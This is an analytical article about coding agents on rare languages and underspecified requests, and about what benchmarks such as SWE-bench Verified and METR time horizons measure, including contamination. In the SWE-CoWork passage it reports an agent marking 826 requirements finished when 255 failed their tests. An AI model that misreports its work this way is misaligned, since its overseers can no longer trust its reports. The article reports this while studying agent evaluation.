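Only the language in this test is rare. SQLite's source code is public, its file format has detailed documentation, and programmers have discussed it for more than twenty years. A model that builds a similar engine in Fortran can draw on all of this. Like the to-do list in Gleam, the MultiLangBench task is a well-known program in a less common language, though it is much larger. MultiLangBench doesn't test a program whose design is also unfamiliar, such as the control software for one laboratory's home-made instrument.

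### Moving programs out of COBOL

In OpenAI's other test, a model must translate an existing COBOL program into another language without changing what the program does. COBOL is scarce in public code but widely used. OpenAI cites IBM figures that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person credit card transactions and 95% of cash-machine transactions. Most of that code belongs to banks and other institutions that don't publish it.

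Old code can be hard to move for reasons besides its language. The documentation may be incomplete and the original programmers may have retired, so some of a company's rules exist only in the code. Suppose an old program rounds half a cent down for one type of account. A model that treated this as a mistake and corrected it during the move would change people's balances.

On the other hand, the old program is an unusually complete specification. When the agent is unsure what the new program should do, it can in principle run the old one on the same input and compare the results. An agent asked to write a new program in COBOL has no existing program to compare against.

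Some models are still very poor at moving code between languages. Vals AI, which evaluates models from many companies, has a code-migration test that it introduces with the example of moving COBOL to Java. The nine lowest-ranked of 79 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Mistral Medium 3.5, scored between 0% and 6.15%. A very low score can also mean that a model had trouble with the harness. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 0.31% and stopped after about six minutes, while some other models worked for hours.

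### One written standard, many languages

In *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, Luu ran a test similar to OpenAI's, but based on a written standard instead of a famous program. Luu gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the public specification for Zstandard, a file compression format, along with its list of corrections. The agents were asked to write a complete decoder, which turns a compressed file back into the original, in a range of languages. They had no internet access and didn't see the tests.

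Luu compared the results with how common each language is on GitHub and found a "weak to moderate" positive correlation. Solutions in popular languages tended to be more correct and cheaper to produce. The worst results were in relatively obscure languages and in assembly language, where programmers write individual processor instructions, which is slow and difficult for people too.

This pattern is milder than the one on the LeetCode problems, where scores were often more than 50 points higher in a popular language than in Erlang or Racket. The agents here could compile and correct their code, and they had an exact specification of what the program had to do. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the models in that study. Any of these differences could have weakened the link with popularity. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a gap, so the agents could still have done very badly in a few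 obscure languages.

Luu mainly wanted to know whether agents work better in dynamic languages such as Python, where programmers don't have to declare types, or in static ones such as Rust and Java. With the model set to medium effort, agents did better in the dynamic languages. At "ultra" effort the results were mixed, and a couple of static languages had the best results. When GPT-4o mini had to answer in a single attempt, it had done much worse in Java, C++ and C#, and type errors were a common cause in C++. An agent with enough time can use the compiler to find such errors and then fix them, which may be why the static languages' disadvantage disappeared at "ultra" effort.

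Luu's explanation for the results in obscure languages is that AI companies probably don't put effort into generating practice problems in them. This is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it. Luu also warns that even closely related tasks can rank languages quite differently, so results from one decoder aren't enough to settle the question.

### What has to exist before an agent can learn

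Tools and targeted training can make up for much of a language's rarity in training data. With tools and no change to its training, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost no Brainfuck problems to solving almost all of them. But Brainfuck is easier to work with than most rare languages, because its rules fit on a page, its interpreter is free, and a computer can quickly check the answer to every problem.

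An agent needs something that will run its code so that it can learn from its mistakes. It also needs a written description of the language, library or file format, because discovering forty undocumented functions by trial and error alone would take a very long time. Finally, it needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because an interpreter reports a misplaced bracket but doesn't detect that a program calculates the wrong tax. Training for a rare area has the same requirements, but the developer has to meet them thousands of times.

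The company that wants a port-checking plug-in could meet all of them fairly easily. The plug-in is in Python, so the agent can run it. The company can provide its API documentation and some existing plug-ins. For tests, it can collect old configuration files and add a few that deliberately assign the same port to two services. Then it may hardly matter that the API never appeared in the model's training data.

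The script for the home-made laboratory instrument is a harder case, even though it uses a popular language. The agent may not be able to run it without the instrument, and a wrong command could ruin a sample or damage the equipment. Somebody could write a simulator, but the agent would learn the simulator's behavior, including any mistakes, and the only full description of the instrument may be in its builder's memory.

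An agent also can't learn what its user wants by running code. A to-do list sorted by date will run without errors and pass every test the agent thinks to write, even if the user wanted it sorted by room. The agent has to ask, guess correctly or find the preference written down.

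## Experiments with missing requirements

When a user asks for a to-do list program without naming a programming language, the model chooses one, along with the libraries, the layout and the order of the tasks. These defaults probably help most with common requests, but users with unusual wishes who don't state them get the same popular choices, even from a model that could easily have written something else.

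### Python by default

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five project descriptions that didn't specify a programming language. The projects were a web server that handles many requests at once, a graphical program for several operating systems, a fast trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a system-level application. The researchers chose projects they considered poorly suited to Python, mostly because it runs slowly. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times.

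Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. No model ever used Rust. For the trading platform, where delays cost money, seven of the eight models used Python most, and five used it in all 100 answers. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used Java in 63% of its answers and C++ in 30%.

Some of these choices are defensible, since the prompt asked only for initial code and many programmers would write the first version of a desktop program in Python. But when Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. The models didn't rank Python highly and sometimes left it out altogether, so they were using it even though they could name languages they ranked higher.

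This is close to the test suggested earlier for guessing by frequency, since each request favoured a less popular language and the models mostly used a popular one anyway. Another possible reason is that a model makes fewer mistakes in Python than in Rust, so working Python may serve the user better than broken Rust. Frequency would still affect the choice of language in that case, but through the model's skill.

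Hints in a request can change a model's default language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Python for about 90% of short programming tasks across six sets. In the one set whose reference solutions are all in Java, it used Java for 53.5% of tasks and Python for 38.8%. The researchers had removed every task that mentioned a language, so the wording of the remaining tasks probably suggested Java.

A fixed default suits most users. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask for a small program want Python, ten want JavaScript, and the assistant can't tell them apart. If it always writes Python, it satisfies 90 of them. If it picks Python at random 90% of the time, it satisfies only 82 on average (81 Python users and one JavaScript user). Always choosing the most popular option is the best policy, so even a modest majority could justify a fixed default. But the same ten people get the wrong language every time,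 even if they ask again. The risk is greatest for users who can't judge the choice. For example, a trading platform written in Python may look fine in a demonstration but be too slow for a real market.

The models' choice of libraries followed the same pattern. They used NumPy in 192 of 305 Python tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, though other wordings gave similar results. They used pandas, a library for tables of data, in 58% of tasks. They never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast.

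All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. An agent working in an existing project makes fewer of these choices, since the project already has a language and libraries.

### How often models guess right

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other half. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if more than 98% of the answers met it.

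By that standard, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters.

Frequency could explain this difference. People want a summary at the top of many kinds of documents, but a weather warning is useful only for some trips. Yang and colleagues think developers have built common format preferences into models during post-training. However, Yang and colleagues didn't count how often people ask for each thing. Conditional requirements are also harder to meet, because the model has to detect when the condition applies.

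The 41.1% depends on which requirements the researchers tested, so it isn't the chance that an assistant will guess any particular unstated requirement. GPT-4o suggested most of the candidates, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. A list with more obvious requirements would have produced a higher figure. None of the jobs involved writing code, where a wrong guess can break the whole program.

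A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that large drops in how often the model met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim.

As prompts listed more requirements, the models' accuracy on them fell by up to 19%, with the largest drop in the smaller Llama model. A method that chose which requirements to state, and left out those the model already met, made prompts up to 43% shorter and still raised accuracy. This fits the earlier calculation that a user gains nothing by asking for what the model would have done anyway, though it is hard to know in advance what that is.

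### Asking the user

An agent can also ask for missing requirements. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which starts from an issue (a written report of a problem). GPT-4o rewrote every issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, such as error messages and code samples.

The agents worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the vague issue and nobody to ask, and with the vague issue and a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user. It answered only from the full issue, and replied that it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there. It also had information about which files needed changing, which a real user often wouldn't have.

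Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided the job into noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. To test the last ability, they required every agent to ask. The table gives the results for five of the six models. The middle column combines the published success rates for issues where the agent did and didn't learn which files to change.

| Model | Vague issues solved after asking | As a share of its score on full issues |
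|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | Up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | Up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% |

These figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 69% of the full issues and Llama 3.1 about 9%. Llama could gain little from asking for the missing details, because it failed most tasks even with all the information.

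The study's headline result is that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%" compared with vague issues and no interaction. This is a relative gain, since no model solved 74% of the issues even after asking questions. For example, an agent that went from solving 20% of the issues to solving 34.8% would have improved by 74%. All six models did significantly better when they could ask questions, but still did significantly worse than with the full issue.

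Noticing missing information was harder for most of the models. Unless told to interact, they usually started work immediately, however little information they had. Even when encouraged to interact, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling vague issues from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. An assistant that asks good questions only when told to is of limited use, because a user who knew the request was incomplete could add the missing details.

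Some agents worked around the missing requirements without asking about them. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code at length and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps from its own knowledge, and its assumptions were right often enough that the researchers suspect they inflated its score. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 well-known Python projects, so a model may have learned much more about them in training than it would about a company's private code.

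The rewritten issues were also vaguer than most real ones, which more often include code, error messages and links. *SWE-Together* (2026) takes a more natural approach by rebuilding tasks from recorded sessions between users and coding agents. A simulated user steps in under the same conditions as the original user did.

### Asking better questions

Users lose patience with an assistant that asks too many questions about a simple task, so the number and quality of its questions matter. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eleven agents on 750 short programming problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o made three vague versions of each problem by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a loose one. Three senior engineers reviewed the 2,250 versions, and the team rewrote or discarded about 12% of GPT-4o's initial output.

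One score is the share of necessary questions that the agent asks. If a sorting problem no longer says which order to use or what to do with duplicates, an agent that asks only about the order scores 0.5. GPT5-Coder scored 0.867 on its first reply, narrowly ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.855 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.852. (Li and colleagues describe this as a lead of 8–9 percentage points, but by their own scores it is less than 2.)

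The agents differed more in how quickly they got the missing technical conditions out of the user. GPT5-Coder identified 66.1% of them in its first reply and recovered 95.1% by the end of the conversation. It needed an average of 1.49 turns for each condition, compared with 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The average counts only the conditions an agent recovers, so an agent that asked one easy question and stopped would look very efficient.

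HumanEval's original problems are widely available online. A model that has memorized one can identify what the vague version lacks, so these scores may overstate how well the agents would question a user about a new task. Familiarity probably helps with ordinary questions too. A model trained on many to-do lists can ask about sorting and reminders, where people's preferences differ, but it may not be able to identify which details matter for a home-made laboratory instrument.

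Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking and then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask them. They again started from SWE-bench Verified, but removed one to three kinds of information from each issue, such as the error message, the expected behaviour or the steps that reproduce the problem. An agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of 700 of these shortened issues, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

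Error information had the strongest link with success, followed by details of how to make the repair. A description of the expected behaviour mattered less, perhaps because an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty file. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also comes from bug repairs, whereas someone who wants a new program has no error message to offer, and the agent mostly needs to know the expected behaviour.

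A good question must also be answerable. Users can answer "What URL appears in the error message?", but few could describe the internal state of a cache manager. The researchers treated a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer. During training, they rewarded CLARITI for asking answerable questions about the most useful kinds of information without repeating any.

With CLARITI's questions, the same agent solved 36.8% of a set of 500 vague issues, which was 88% of its score with the full text. GPT-5's questions led to the same result but averaged 5.1 per issue, compared with 3.0 for CLARITI. CLARITI has 8 billion parameters, so asking good questions evidently doesn't require a very large model. Results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers added irrelevant material.

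### When 26 colleagues hold the requirements

In a company, often no single person knows everything a program must do. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 development assignments in 101 real projects, covering 11 programming languages and 12 kinds of application. Each agent started with a brief handoff in a simulated firm of 26 colleagues. It had to gather the requirements from them and from workplace records, deal with contradictions, and make the changes. Private tests then checked the result.

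The tasks in this test were large. According to Cornelißen's German article about the test, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the average handoff was just over 200 words long, and the average reference solution had nearly 3,000 lines of new code in 60 files. On average, six colleagues held the important requirements, and the agent had eight hours.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
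|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The target tests are those that fail before the change and should pass after it. An agent completes an assignment only if all the tests pass. None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged no messages to colleagues, so it learned less than 2% of the requirements they held.

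In the study's most useful comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they didn't complete any more assignments, so missing information was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra passed almost 79% of the tests with full requirements, but as in the earlier example with 20 design choices, getting most things right doesn't make the whole program correct.

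Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, according to Cornelißen.

The agent also failed to act on requirements it had learned. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one the agent already knew. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. These failures call for better checking rather than a better brief, whether the task is common or rare.

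GPT-5.6 Terra played the colleagues, and real colleagues might answer differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test of office work, warns that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or more patient than people. Newer models may also do better at this kind of work. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which simulates a nine-hour office day without the programming, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days in full, though 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

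### An experiment that would vary both

None of these experiments varied both how common the task was and how much the user had specified. Ambig-SWE and CLARITI used issues from popular Python projects, and ClarEval used well-known kinds of puzzle, so all three tested missing details only on familiar tasks. SWE-CoWork covers more languages, but its assignments come from 101 different projects, so comparing common assignments with rare ones would also mean comparing easy ones with hard ones. CloudAPIBench supplied documentation for both common and rare APIs, but documentation explains how to write a call, not what the user wants.

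A cleaner experiment could use an open model and two invented libraries for building small office programs. The libraries would be equally complex but have different function names and conventions, such as whether a list shows its newest or oldest items first. Researchers would train one copy of the model on 10,000 programs that use library A and 100 that use library B, and another copy with those numbers swapped. Any difference in difficulty between the libraries would then cancel out.

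Both copies would then write the same set of new programs with each library. One version of the request would be a single sentence, and another would state every requirement. All prompts would include the library's manual, so that a model wouldn't fail just because it hadn't learned a function's name. The figures below are invented. They give the share of requirements met, and show how the results could separate the two ways frequency might help.

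| Library | One sentence | All requirements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Unfamiliar, if the model only guesses worse | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Unfamiliar, if the model only writes worse code | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Testing only the one-sentence requests would not distinguish the two unfamiliar cases. Testing the full requests as well would show whether the user could solve the problem by giving more detail, or whether the model needed more training or better examples.

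In some of the tasks, the hidden requirements should differ from the library's usual conventions. If the model fills gaps with the choices most common in its training data, familiarity with the library should stop helping in the short version of those tasks and may hurt, as it did for the users who wanted something other than Python. Familiarity should help again when the request states the unusual choices.

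A third version could let the model ask a simulated user questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is a good template. Its incomplete requests come from real conversations between clients and freelancers, and its simulated client has the full requirements. It also specifies how the finished program must receive input and deliver output, so the same tests can check very different programs. If familiarity also helps a model choose its questions, asking would close less of the gap for the unfamiliar library than for the familiar one.

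The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 separate programs for each combination of library and request, chance could shift the difference between the two gains in whole-program pass rates by about 20 points in either direction. With 400, the margin would be about 10 points. Using the same programs in every combination would usually narrow the margin further, and so would scoring each requirement separately.

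Outsiders can't control what the leading commercial models are trained on, but they could ask the same agents for the same programs in Python and Gleam, using both short and full requests and providing a manual for each language. The result would be less certain than if they controlled the training, because Gleam may be harder or easier to use for these programs, and because the amount of public Gleam code is only a rough guide to how much Gleam the models were trained on.

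## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Most comparisons of AI coding assistants rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark usually yields a single pass rate, which depends on both the model and the mix of common and rare tasks in the set.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a model completes a share a(t) of tasks of type t, and that type makes up a share q(t) of the benchmark. The model's score is the sum of q(t)a(t) over all types. A user's own work has a different mix, p(t), so the user's expected success rate is the sum of p(t)a(t).

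This invented example has only two types of task. Rare tasks make up 10% of the benchmark and 60% of the user's work.

| | Common tasks | Rare tasks | Benchmark score | User's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 35% | 89% | 59% |
| Model 2 | 97% | 70% | 94.3% | 80.8% |

Model 1's benchmark score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 35 = 89, and its rate for this user is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 35 = 59. The two models' benchmark scores differ by about 5 points, but their rates for this user differ by almost 22 points.

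When tasks are either common or rare, the benchmark score exceeds the user's success rate by the difference between the user's and the benchmark's shares of rare tasks, times the gap between the model's success rates on common and rare tasks. For Model 1 that is 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, and for Model 2 it is 0.5 × 27 = 13.5 points. The score is accurate for a user with the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, or for a model that does equally well on both types.

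A benchmark can also rank models in the wrong order for some users. For example, 90% of a benchmark's tasks might be common and 10% rare, while 40% of a user's tasks are common and 60% rare. A model that completes 99% of common tasks and 30% of rare ones would score 92.1% on the benchmark, and a model that completes 94% and 60% would score 90.6%. The user would succeed 57.6% of the time with the first model and 73.6% with the second.

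A benchmark's overall score does not show how well a model handles rare tasks. If 90% of the tasks are common and the rest are rare, a model could score 90% by completing every common task and no rare ones, or by completing every rare task and about 89% of the common ones.

### Contamination, familiarity and difficulty

The formula assumes that a model does as well on the benchmark's tasks as on the user's tasks of the same type. This can be false even when the benchmark has the right mix of task types. For example, a model might repair nearly every bug in a test based on Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, because its training data included those repairs (contamination), because the data included a lot of other Django code (familiarity), or because the bugs are easy.

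These explanations have different consequences for users. Contamination doesn't help someone whose bug hasn't been fixed yet. Familiarity with Django is a real ability that helps anyone who uses Django, but it won't help much with a company's private framework. If the bugs are easy, the model should do well on other easy repairs but may fail on harder ones, even in Django.

Researchers have several ways to look for these causes, and each leaves room for other explanations.

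| Comparison | What a lower score may reveal | What else could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, from after the model's training | Contamination | The new problems may be harder |
| The same problems with names and layout changed | Contamination, or familiarity with that particular code | The changes may make the code harder to understand |
| Problems from private codebases | Contamination or familiarity | Private code may be messier or less well documented |
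| Rare items against common ones, by a frequency proxy | Lack of familiarity | The rare items may be harder |

Comparing scores by both the age of the bugs and the popularity of the framework helps separate contamination from lack of familiarity. If a model does worse on new Django bugs than on old ones, contamination is a likely reason, because the model is equally familiar with Django in both cases. If it does even worse on new bugs of equal difficulty in an obscure framework, the further drop probably comes from lack of familiarity with that framework.

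### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The six agents that differed so widely in esoteric languages scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent gets the project's code from before the repair and has to fix the issue without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and nothing else has stopped working.

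Almost half of the score depends on repairs to one very well-known framework, Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 problems. A high score is good evidence that an assistant can help someone who maintains a Django site, but it is little evidence of how well the assistant would handle Kotlin or a firm's internal tools.

The issues are also better written than average, because OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. The reviewers judged that all but 45 of these would take an experienced engineer an hour or less. A model's score therefore depends mostly on short, well-described repairs in famous Python projects.

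### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if the function has any other name. Other tests checked for extra features. An issue from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

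The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble solving, but the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the 500. A model that could neither recall nor guess the hidden details would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model could gain more from recalling the original fixes than from improving at programming.

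OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Such knowledge is useful to people who work with Django, but here it also supplied part of the answer.

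OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least one repair, and Gemini did so from the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems each model had memorized. The examples prove that some contamination exists but don't show how much it raised the scores.

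### Measuring the effect of memory

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models which file needed changing to resolve an issue. The models saw the issue and the name of its project, but none of the project's files.

| Source of the issues | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% |
| Other problems from the original SWE-bench | 64% |
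| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% |

A model can name the right file without having memorised the repair, since a good general knowledge of Django includes where its login code is. The drop on newer issues is better evidence of contamination, because the older and newer issues come from the same projects. But part of the drop may have another cause, such as newer issues involving files that didn't exist when the models were trained.

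On average, the models were no more accurate on newer issues from the 12 SWE-bench projects than on issues from the seven other projects, so the averages don't support Liang and colleagues' further conclusion that the models had a special advantage on those 12. This comparison is uncertain, because the paper's text gives higher figures for the newer issues than its chart does.

In another test, the researchers had models continue the code from just before each repair in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some changes are short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't run this test on new problems for comparison.

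A model may have memorized a repair it could have worked out anyway, so evidence of memorization doesn't show how much memorization raised its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring this by disguising the code. They renamed files and functions consistently, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code around each bug. The programs still behaved the same way.

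| Model | Original problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Increase in actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation.

Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue had almost none. A tester who only paraphrases the problems may therefore miss most of the advantage. The agents spent over 80% of their extra actions exploring the code. On one Django problem, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and made the same repair both times.

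The new names could also have made the code harder to understand, because a name like "ledger" doesn't describe a query. To check, Chen and colleagues tried the disguise on 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This isn't strong evidence, because a drop as steep as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five problems, which chance could have hidden. The number of actions the model took is more convincing evidence, because it rose by 8% on the new problems, compared with 76% on the old ones. This suggests that the disguise mainly removed an advantage the model had on familiar code.

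The three models in the table kept between 76% and 92% of their original scores. Knowledge of these particular projects and repairs therefore seems to account for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the scores. The disguise doesn't remove broader familiarity, because the code is still Python and Django is still organised like a web framework. Scores might drop much more on an unfamiliar kind of program.

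### SWE-bench Pro and private code

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from public projects and start-ups' private code, and AI developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the private code. In Scale AI's first results, from September 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public problems and 15% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%.

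These differences are in the direction we would expect if familiarity raised scores. But the start-ups' code could also be harder to work with, and Claude's gap is small enough to be due to chance. A better comparison would pair private problems with public ones that need similar amounts of work, as judged by engineers who know each codebase.

OpenAI also ran its contamination check on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

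Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose quickly after the first results. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. This gap doesn't establish Clauday's conclusion that half of the model's apparent skill was "leakage", because SWE-bench Pro's problems are also harder, with reference solutions that average more than 100 lines over several files. When Chen and colleagues removed familiar names and layouts without making the task larger, the models lost at most a quarter of their scores.

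Newer results on private code are hard to interpret. In *The benchmark that should make everyone pause*, claudenews (2026) discusses a September report that the best coding agent failed 60% of the time on private codebases, and rightly asks what counted as a failure. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one test is much more useful than one that never finds the bug. Without results on matching public tasks, we also can't tell whether the agent failed because the code was private.

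### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its "50% time horizon". The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

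The curve depends only on how long a task takes, so a two-hour repair in Python and a two-hour job in COBOL count as equally difficult. METR's choice of tasks at each length therefore determines how much each kind of work counts toward the score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the test had few tasks lasting two to four hours, and that many of those were security contests. A developer could have lengthened a model's time horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other tasks of that length.

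METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and doubled the number that take people at least eight hours to about 30. Only five took people 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so estimates of the longest time horizons still depended on very few tasks.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can affect a model's score even without contamination. METR (2026) found in March that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, made little difference to most models' 50% horizons but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR attributes this drop to the model's high scores on a public set of AI research tasks. Those scores appeared to be legitimate, so the model was apparently better at these tasks than at others of similar length.

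In November 2026, METR published results on a new set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

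The speed of improvement is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

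### Do checkable tasks favour common work?

A rare task can be easy to check. For example, a computer can test a sorting program in Brainfuck as easily as one in Python. Designing a to-do list is common but hard to check, because no automatic test can determine whether a user will like the layout.

Tasks with easily checked answers are likely to be more familiar to a model than work in general, because they tend to be the easiest kind for developers to add in post-training. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and warned that other work may not have improved as fast. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure how much more familiar the checkable tasks are.

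METR's November report also included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas all models were clearly below it a year earlier. These tasks may be hard for models because they are unfamiliar or hard to practise, or because good judgment is difficult for anyone.

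OpenAI's figures suggest that a task's type can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents do research work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of work, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Length may explain some of this difference, since some types of work probably take longer than others, but a single time horizon would not show the difference.

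*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with ones based on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the longer horizons from other benchmark scores, so they aren't METR measurements. Rare tasks could explain part of the gap, but the internal requests may also have been less complete than METR's instructions or held to a stricter standard of success.

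### Unfamiliar tests become familiar

One response to these problems is to build a test unlike anything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%.

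By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result. That run used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness. Which model appears to be ahead therefore depends on which of Astra's results a report gives.

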